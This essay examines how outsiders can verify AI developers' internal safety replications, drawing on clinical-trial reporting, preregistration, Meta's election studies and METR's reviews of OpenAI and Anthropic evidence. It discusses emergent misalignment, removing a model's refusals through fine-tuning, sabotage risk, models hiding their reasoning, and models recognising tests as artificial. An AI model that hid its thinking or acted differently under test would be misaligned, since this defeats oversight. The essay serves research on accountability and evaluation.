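Registered reports suit internal replications quite well. *Royal Society Open Science* already commits to publishing any methodologically sound replication of a finding it has published. A journal that published an outside group's result on an open-weight model could make the same commitment to the developer of a closed model, and the outside group could review the plan. Reviewing a plan typically adds several months, though, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The reviewers could avoid this problem by approving a plan that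 names the developer's next release as the model to test.

In-principle acceptance binds only the journal, however. A developer that disliked its results could choose not to submit them, and readers would notice only if the plan were public. In 2018, only half of 70 journals that offered registered reports required researchers to make the approved plan public. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87% of 213 journals did.

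### Who keeps a promise to publish?

Nobody enforced the 2007 law's obligation to publish, and most trial results were late or missing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, searched the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523 (36%). Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time.

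The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial whose results are overdue. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of any fine. An FDA official told them that the agency preferred voluntary compliance. In April 2026 the FDA announced that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. The comparable figure for 2019 is the 36% of trials without results, not the 59% that missed the deadline. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of trial, and reporting has improved modestly at best. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found that the FDA's public list of violations showed no fines in the previous five years.

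Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Two lawyers whom Al-Faruque interviewed thought that many sponsors don't know they have to report results, or are busy and forget the deadline. Both explanations are probably true of some trials, which makes a missing result harder to interpret. If AI developers failed to publish for innocent reasons as often as trial sponsors leave results unreported, the 94% in the earlier example of a missed deadline would drop to about 69%.

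Still, DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because sponsors had registered the trials. They also set up a public website, updated daily, that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. If a developer only promises to be open about safety, outsiders can't tell which results are missing. To be checkable, the promise would need to name each study when work on it begins and give a date for the results. It would also need to cover exceptions. The US law lets sponsors delay reporting in certain cases, such as when the FDA has not yet approved the product, and 666 trials in DeVito and colleagues' data had official permission to delay. A developer might reasonably want to hold back results that would help people misuse its model, but if the company alone decides when this exception applies, it can use it to withhold any result.

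### A registration form for experiments on AI

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that covers details missing from psychology preregistration forms, such as model versions. The template is meant for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants, but most of it applies equally well to safety tests.

To show why such a form is needed, Vaccaro tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three kinds of background instruction, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6 on the scale used to measure anchoring. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that the anchor pushed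 estimates away, to above one. A researcher could have defended any one of these versions as a reasonable design and, depending on the choice, reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

The template asks researchers to commit themselves on several matters before they collect data:

- They identify the model by its exact version, not its product name. For an open-weight model they add the checkpoint's hash.
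- They fix the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word. These include temperature (how random the choice is), top-p (how many unlikely words the model may consider), the random seed, and limits on length and retries.
- They provide every prompt word for word, because small changes in wording or formatting can change the model's behaviour.
- They disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but readers should know about it.
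- They separate confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for new ideas. For the confirmatory analyses they specify the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, and how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another model grades the answers, they name its version and give its instructions.

Researchers who plan to test several prompts or models must list and report them all. They can also let one stage of a study depend on an earlier one, as long as they write the rule beforehand. One of Vaccaro's examples is switching to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in the pilot. Finally, they confirm that data collection has not begun.

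A replication of emergent misalignment needs some extra entries, because the developer trains the model as well as questioning it. The following invented entry is for a closed "Model X":

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on insecure code makes Model X misaligned on questions unrelated to code |
| Model | Model X, 1 October release, launch checkpoint (hash attached), without filters or hidden instructions |
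| Training | 6,000 examples of insecure code, or 6,000 of secure code for comparison; ten runs on each, seeds 1 to 10; learning rate and number of steps attached; only the final checkpoint counts |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, top-p 1, at most 600 tokens (word fragments), ten answers per question, retries only after a server error |
| Prompts | Exact text of 100 questions attached |
| Pilot runs | Four runs at different learning rates, tested on 20 other questions; 1% to 4% of answers misaligned; the team saw these results before registering |
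| Confirmatory analysis | Percentage of misaligned answers after insecure code minus percentage after secure code, with a 95% interval that allows for variation between runs and between questions |
| Grading | Grader's version and instructions attached; refusals and garbled answers count as not misaligned |
| Checks | The same procedure finds the effect in a named open-weight model; Model X writes insecure code in at least 80% of new coding tasks; no more than 15% of answers are unusable |
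| Replicated | The whole interval is above 3 points and all checks pass |
| Not replicated | The whole interval is below 3 points and all checks pass |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes 3 points, or a check fails |
| Exploratory analyses | Results by topic, earlier checkpoints, other datasets |
| Publication | All runs, by 1 March, whatever the verdict |

The verdict depends on the whole interval because the usual test of significance asks only whether the difference could be zero. If all the checks pass, four possible results would come out like this:

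| Difference (points) | 95% interval | Usual test | Registered verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 to 15 | Significant | Replicated |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Not significant | Not replicated |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | Significant | Inconclusive |
| 1 | −4 to 6 | Not significant | Inconclusive |

A developer could most easily mislead people with the result in the bottom row. It could truthfully announce that it had found no significant effect, even though its data are compatible with a rise of six points. Chambers and Tzavella warn reviewers against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, and recommend methods that can show an effect to be absent or negligibly small. The rule for "not replicated" similarly requires evidence that any effect is smaller than three points.

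The rule would also have determined the verdict in the earlier invented case, where a closed model gave 4% misaligned answers after insecure code and 1% after secure code. With 500 independent answers in each group, the interval around the difference runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The registered verdict would be "inconclusive", so the developer could not report that it had failed to replicate the finding.

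The verdict depends heavily on the three-point threshold. If the developer set it at ten instead, a clear rise of six points, with an interval from four to eight, would count as "not replicated". The outside group that found the original effect should therefore agree to the threshold before the first confirmatory run. Even then, the developer should publish the difference and its interval alongside the verdict, because an effect of two points could matter in a product with millions of users.

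### Looking first and registering afterwards

The main objection is that the developer can run the experiment privately, see the results, and register the plan afterwards. A clinical trial is hard to carry out in secret because it needs patients, clinics and ethical approval, whereas a training run needs only the company's own computers and a few staff. The date on a registration proves only that the plan existed by then, so the developer may already have had the results.

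Vaccaro discusses a version of this objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through many designs without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to want a commitment, but it doesn't show that researchers will keep it. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilot runs, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if they also share their code and raw outputs. That risk is much smaller when only the developer can query the model, so an internal replication needs further safeguards.

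An early look could bias the result in two ways. The developer may have seen a reassuring result by luck, which will probably not repeat if it registers that design and honestly runs it again with new seeds. Or it may have found a setting that reliably hides the effect, in which case a new run will give the same reassuring result. The check that Model X has learned to write insecure code would not necessarily catch this, because a model trained at Schreiber and Goldstein's reduced learning rate could well pass. That rate removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment but little of its task performance. A better defence is to register a range of learning rates, chosen with the outside group, and report the results for all of them. Vaccaro suggests the same approach for prompts and models, with a rule fixed in advance for combining the results.

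Run logs would make it harder for a developer to secretly look at results before registering its plan. The developer's systems could record the time, model, data and settings of every training job, and send a hash of each day's log to an outside body. If someone later deleted an embarrassing run, the log would no longer match its hash. An auditor who found a dozen similar jobs before the registration date could ask why the plan listed only four pilot runs. But if staff ran the experiment on machines outside the logging system, the log would still look complete, and an outsider would have no obvious way to detect the missing run.

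Another safeguard is to have an outside body write the test questions and keep them secret. The developer registers its plan, trains the models and sends hashes of the finished checkpoints. It receives the questions only after that, so it can't have chosen its design by looking at results on them, and it has to return all the answers within, say, a day. This safeguard probably gives the most protection for the effort of any available, because it requires no access to the company's systems and little work beyond writing the questions. The developer can still write similar questions and practise on them, and the hashes don't prove that the answers came from those checkpoints. The outside body also needs new questions each time, because the developer has seen the old ones.

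In results-blind review, journal reviewers judge a study before seeing its results, which the authors already know. Chambers and Tzavella note that this protects against the journal's preference for exciting findings but leaves the authors free to select what they report. The authors' selection is the bigger worry for a developer's replication, so results-blind review would not solve the problem.

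To find runs that logs and secret questions miss, an outside observer could ask staff individually what they had tried before registration, compare their accounts with the logs and computing bills, and be in the room when the team first opened the results. Staff may find it harder to lie to someone who can question their colleagues than to omit a run from a form. But the observer would still depend on the company for access, and could warn the public about a problem only if the company could not block the report.

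## An outside observer at a company's own experiments: Meta's 2020 election studies

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent three years observing experiments that Meta ran on its own products. The company, then called Facebook, had agreed in 2020 to let 17 academics work with its staff to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Wagner concluded that the research was trustworthy but that others should not copy the arrangement. A year after the first papers came out, another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the Facebook feed during one of the experiments, and that the paper on that experiment had not mentioned them.

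### Who controlled what

When Facebook (2020) announced the project, it promised that it would not pay the academics, would register the study plans in advance together with them, and would claim no veto over publication. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose its other 15 members. Both already chaired committees of Social Science One, a body through which academics get access to Facebook data.

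A paper on another of the project's experiments, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describes in detail how the two teams divided the work:

| Stage | Who did the work | What Meta controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and plans | Academics proposed studies, and both teams wrote the plans | Meta could reject a study on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds |
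| Data collection | Meta recruited most participants and recorded their activity; NORC, a survey organisation, ran the surveys | Meta held the raw platform data |
| Analysis | Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw data into tables and ran most of the first analyses; academics reviewed the code | Meta decided which data the academics could see |
| Writing | Academics wrote the drafts and had the final say | Meta could ask only for changes that protected confidential or personal information |
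| Money | Meta paid for the research, and the academics took none | Meta set the overall budget |

Wagner told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. The academics on Meta's 2020 election studies wanted no financial tie to the company, so they never had the raw data on their own computers. They read the code, watched Meta's staff run it on a shared screen and, where possible, reran analyses on a Meta system using data stripped of identifying details. They could catch mistakes in the code, but they had to trust Meta's staff about the data that went into it.

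Allcott and colleagues disclose one error that the team could not fully repair. The team had attached incorrect information about advertisements to Instagram participants' records. By the time anyone noticed, the team had cut the links between those records and people's accounts to protect privacy, so it could recover correct information for only 13% of these participants. The error did not affect the experiment's main results. Meta refused to release the number of minutes people spent on its apps, which it regards as sensitive business information, so the paper gives usage only relative to the average.

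The team registered its plans on 23 September 2020 but kept them private until the papers appeared, so outsiders could not use them to spot overdue studies. Facebook had expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, and the first four appeared in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, put the planned total at 16 papers in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). By May 2025, the updated version of Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) listed six papers.

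### The chronological feed experiment

Guess and colleagues published one of the studies' first four papers, in *Science*. Facebook normally uses an algorithm to choose which posts people see first, and some critics had suggested that showing the newest posts first would make users less politically polarised. To test this, the researchers recruited consenting American adults through an invitation at the top of their feeds, and randomly assigned them to keep the normal feed or get a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The Facebook comparison covered about 23,000 people, and the researchers ran a parallel experiment on Instagram.

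The participants agreed to share their activity on the platforms and to answer up to five surveys. According to Iyer, the researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce disagreement on political issues and hostility towards the other party. They also expected people to learn less about the campaign and participate less in politics.

The chronological feed substantially changed what people saw on Facebook. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the total to 48.1%, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so the share from sources in between rose. Uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

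Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in polarisation, knowledge of the election or the news, or political participation, including turnout.

This is good evidence that three months of a chronological feed did not transform people's politics, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is harmless. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may be too short, and that people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds used the algorithm. Wagner added that researchers are probably least likely to find a fall in polarisation during an election.

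### Wagner's access and verdict

Wagner was the project's rapporteur, meaning he observed the process and reported on how it went. He joined in June 2020 and watched more than 500 hours of meetings, comprising 350 virtual meetings and two days of meetings in person. He conducted 41 interviews with members of the two teams and could read emails, drafts, the project's governing documents and the journals' reviews. He did not co-author any of the papers.

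Accounts differ slightly on who chose him. Facebook wrote that it had invited him, but Allcott and colleagues write that the research team appointed him. They add that he was not a paid employee of Meta, but they do not say who, if anyone, paid for his time. An observer's report ought to include this information, since 500 hours is about three months of full-time work.

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* alongside the first papers. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". He found that the academics controlled the methods and the interpretation. The two teams often disagreed about methods, and the academics did not always take the advice of Meta's staff. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, which gave them little opportunity to interfere.

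Wagner nevertheless described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission", because Meta set its limits. Some of them wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation or help people recognise false claims, but Meta would not allow it. They could only switch off or alter parts of the existing product, so they could not find out whether Meta could have built a better one.

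Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that these were probably the studies least likely to find large effects. He thought Meta might have wanted reassuring first headlines, or its researchers might simply have put the quickest analyses first. Although he had attended the meetings, he could not tell which explanation was right. The academics agreed to the order, and randomised experiments are also easier to publish in leading journals.

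Wagner had the same difficulty with a request for data. The lead academics on one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom on Facebook, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all, and that another team on the project was using a different kind. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer other information.

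The Columbia Journalism Review gave a more favourable account of Meta's cooperation. It cited Wagner and several of the academics as saying that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested. This is compatible with what the former employees said, because people can request only the data they know about.

Neil Malhotra, one of the academics, defended the arrangement in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. He argued that researchers who want a company's internal data must either work with the company or wait for the law to change. Wagner agreed that the academics could not have done these studies without Meta. But he objected to treating the project as a model, partly because researchers at poorer institutions could not afford to refuse the company's money as this group had.

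### How Meta used the results

Clegg wrote that the findings added to research showing little sign that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought that parts of the statement went beyond what the papers showed, and *Science* also objected to the statement. Wagner also pointed out that no serious researcher claims that social media is the only cause of polarisation, so evidence against that claim does little to show how much Facebook contributes.

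Clegg mentioned in his statement that Wagner had observed the project throughout. He quoted Wagner's summary of the experimental results but not his conclusion about independence by permission. Meta could therefore benefit from Wagner's credibility without repeating his main criticism.

The academics had prepared for something like this. They hired their own publicity firm and refused to meet with Meta's. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and the company waited. But neither the academics nor Wagner could control the statement's wording.

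### Emergency changes during the experiment

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science* about the feed experiment. Around the 2020 election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. For part of the experiment, the group that kept the normal feed was therefore not getting Facebook's usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes, which became public through the press and a congressional inquiry.

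Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate dataset that Meta gave researchers, which records how often people viewed links to news sites. From election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They got similar results with a second set of reliability ratings for the sites.

This matters because Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. A rough calculation shows how much of that gap the emergency changes might explain. Call the chronological feed's share 100, which makes the algorithm's share 59.1. If the changes had cut the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been

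59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78,

or 22% below the chronological feed. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. If the cut applied only on those days, the average reduction was about 13.4%, and the share without it would have been

59.1 / 0.866 ≈ 68,

or 32% below. On these assumptions, Facebook's usual algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but the temporary changes explain between about a fifth and a half of the reported gap.

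The calculation assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues are cautious about the first assumption. They did not have the exact dates of most of the changes, and they measured untrustworthiness differently from Guess and colleagues, who classified content by the record of whoever posted it. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the drop, in which case the changes had a larger effect than 24%.

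Random assignment still made the comparison between the two groups fair for those three months, but the result is harder to apply to ordinary times. This also affects the finding on polarisation, because if the emergency changes made the feed milder than usual, the experiment could have missed harm that the usual algorithm does. Comparing the two feeds separately before and after 3 November would be the most direct way to check how much the changes mattered.

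Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that comparing the existing algorithm with some other ranking system might have produced different results. This does not really answer the criticism that the existing algorithm itself changed during the experiment. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. If so, the academics could have mentioned the changes, since they had the final say over the text. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, said that no correction was warranted. But another election was approaching, and he wanted people who cited the paper to know about the concerns, so he and a colleague published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024).

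Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics had preregistered the experiment, but that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, even afterward. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its product for the study and change it back later. Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse Meta of doing this, and Meta clearly had another reason to limit false claims about the election, but the effect on the experiment is the same whatever the motive.

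Outsiders can now reanalyse some of the project's data. ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* explains that researchers can apply to use it in a restricted online workspace. This lets them check the statistics, but they cannot check how the code treated the original records on Meta's systems or find out why Meta changed the feed when it did.

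### What an observer could add to an internal replication

An AI developer has much the same advantage over outsiders as Meta had. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) notes that pharmaceutical, tobacco and food companies have also biased research, but that academics in those fields can often generate their own data. Social media platforms hold their data exclusively, as does the developer of a closed model.

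Wagner's favourable verdict should not automatically be applied to an internal replication, because Meta's project also had the safeguard of seventeen outside academics with reputations to protect, who helped design the studies, checked the code and controlled the text. In an internal replication, the developer's own staff do all of this, and the observer may be the only outsider. That observer would need enough technical skill to follow the training code, and permission to bring in someone else for anything they lack the knowledge to assess.

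In other ways, a replication should be easier to observe. Outsiders have already chosen the question and published a method, so the developer has less room to steer the study. A fine-tuning experiment may take days or weeks, while Wagner spent three years on Meta's project. A social media feed changes constantly, but a developer can freeze a checkpoint and let the observer compare its hash before and after the study. The observer would still have to take the developer's word that this checkpoint is the model customers use.

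A frozen checkpoint would also not reveal temporary changes to the product around it. Suppose a developer agrees to test whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and adds a stricter filter a week before the test. The observer watches the team ask every registered question and confirms that 1% of the answers were dangerous. A month later the developer removes the filter because customers complain, and the rate rises to 6%. The observer's report was accurate but no longer describes the product. The developer should therefore give the observer a dated list of changes to the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, from the day it agreed to the study until several months after publication. The developer should also mark which changes are temporary.

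The developer can also choose which findings to repeat. If outsiders publish ten worrying results and the developer invites an observer to watch it replicate only the two it expects to come out well, the observer can honestly approve both studies, but the public would learn nothing about the other eight. An observer cannot force the developer to run them, but could publish a list of the studies outsiders proposed and the developer's reasons for refusing. Wagner needed access to people who remembered the early discussions to report that Meta had ruled out new features, so an observer should arrive before the plan is final.

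The network data episode suggests that precise questions can miss important information. An observer who asks "Did you run this experiment at another learning rate?" may get a truthful no from someone who ran it on another dataset. It would be better to ask each staff member to describe in writing any other run, result or data that might change a reader's conclusion. Staff might fear for their jobs if they answered fully. Wagner recommended legal protection for researchers at social media companies who share information with outsiders, and AI developers' staff would need something similar.

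Finally, the observer needs a way to respond when the developer announces the result. The agreement could require the developer to send the observer any public statement that mentions the observation, and to print the observer's summary in full beside it. If Meta had accepted such a rule, people who read Clegg's statement would also have read that the academics' independence depended on Meta's permission.

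## Reviewing evidence without rerunning it: gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk reports

In a methodology review, outside experts only read the developer's evidence and comment on it, so it takes much less time than the three years Wagner spent observing Meta. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has reviewed an OpenAI experiment and three of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. None of these was an internal replication, but METR had to judge results from experiments it could not rerun, as a reviewer of an internal replication would.

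### Why OpenAI asked for a review

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. A criminal could remove such a model's refusals and train it further on dangerous subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried this before the release. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with harmful requests, then trained one version on biology and another on hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They tested whether either version would reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached the High threshold.

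OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. It explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that repeating the work would have taken infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. This is a good reason for not repeating the training, but a weaker one for not repeating the tests, since testing a finished model takes far fewer resources than training it. SecureBio ran its own tests on a fine-tuned version, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A developer could divide an internal replication in the same way, by doing the training itself and letting outsiders run the tests.

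The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to METR, the draft's preliminary results came from a different model, OpenAI's closed o4-mini, and OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers could therefore improve the main experiment as well as criticise it, much as reviewers of a registered report can, although no journal was holding OpenAI to an approved plan.

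OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to improve the attempt to draw out dangerous abilities or add a test. It also had to bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. A deadline is understandable before a launch, but this one probably ruled out the slowest and most expensive improvements. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

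### What METR recommended

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had come close to the High threshold by beating the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so this one test could decide whether a model counted as High. On METR's advice, OpenAI checked the test more carefully and trained gpt-oss on similar problems. It reran all the models on a corrected version because an earlier version had inflated scores. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below the experts.

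METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes this decision holistically. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders cannot check the preregistration. OpenAI could at least have published a hash of the thresholds before the experiment.

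Even the published baselines are confusing. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores, while OpenAI's model card calls it the experts' consensus score.

METR counted how many of its recommendations OpenAI had adopted:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
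| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's figure was nine. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed.

Another discrepancy, in the number of high-urgency recommendations, is harder to explain. OpenAI writes that the reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of them high-urgency, and that it acted on 11, including nine of the high-urgency ones. But METR marked only six of its recommendations as high-urgency, and the other reviewers can have made only five recommendations between them, so at most 11 could be high-urgency. OpenAI may have split one item in two, but outsiders can't tell because nobody has published the full list.

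OpenAI did give reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the others did not. This is a sensible reason, but keeping ProtocolQA may also have made the High threshold harder to reach, since it was the test o3 had fallen short on. Outsiders would need to see the thresholds to know whether it did.

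### OpenAI's control over publication

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The excerpts require that research publications be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". They treat the outputs of unreleased models, the assessors' own work and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its approval to those grounds. It offers to pay all its assessors, though it notes that some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and credit for using them.

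METR had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval. It reports that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked for one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, and it removed the comparison because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

This deletion was short, but it matters because, outside OpenAI, only METR and the other reviewers could compare the draft with the final paper. METR could still tell readers that it had removed something and roughly what the deleted text concerned. A contract for reviewing an internal replication should also let the reviewer describe any change to the hypotheses, tests or thresholds.

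### Testing the claim after release

Outsiders could test part of OpenAI's claim once the weights were public. Anyone with enough money and skill can now try to train a version of gpt-oss that is more dangerous than OpenAI's worst-case estimate. A single success would show that the estimate was too low. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence for the estimate, because another group might do better.

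No outside group appears to have published a full repetition of the experiment. Repeating it would be difficult because Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's internal training software and some internal data. They also described the procedure only in outline, to avoid instructing attackers, and did not release the fine-tuned models. They tested a near-final checkpoint, not the released one, so even an exact repetition might produce slightly different scores. A group that got higher scores would also need to know OpenAI's thresholds to say whether its model was High.

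Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum, since their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. Still, OpenAI took a risk that the developer of a closed model does not. If it had exaggerated how hard gpt-oss is to misuse, someone could have exposed this later, although OpenAI could not have recalled the weights by then.

### Anthropic's first risk report

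Anthropic gave its reviewers much more access than OpenAI gave its own. In 2025 it wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a two-month review of that report. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and internal evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4. They could also question staff in a shared chat channel and on calls.

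METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had told METR everything else researchers would consider essential. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees see them so that someone might notice a false answer.

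METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed to interview only one person before publishing, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a weak check, but the method is promising because a company that lied on the checklist would have to worry about what each employee might say in private.

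The checklist helped correct one error. Anthropic had answered that it put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who read only the public version could not have caught the error.

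METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its final review listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team wrote that it largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern. The team published the report without waiting for a consensus.

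### Two more critical reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. They doubted that Anthropic's tests would have revealed hidden bad goals, because the model might recognise a test as artificial. They also objected that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous abilities. They wrote that their confidence came partly from the fact that the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

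The survey caused more problems in May, when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have shown the same unanimous result whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at zero.

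Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people believed the model met the threshold. It had already disclosed that five of them had at first given a different answer and that it had followed up with them. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people considered it unlikely that the model met the threshold and one had not answered. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

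METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, so it would be misleading to report just that METR agreed with Anthropic. Reviewers of an internal replication should say separately whether they believe the conclusion and whether the developer's evidence supports it.

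METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one of the report as first received and another that accounts for Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends reading the original version. Publishing both is useful because a review of only the final text would leave out the mistakes that the reviewers helped to fix.

### Redactions and private answers

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions in the first report. METR described what kind of material Anthropic had removed and said whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed material was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

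Only two pieces of redacted information mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate, adjusted for better algorithms, of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR could not verify this estimate. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, but persuaded it to describe in the public report what it had shared.

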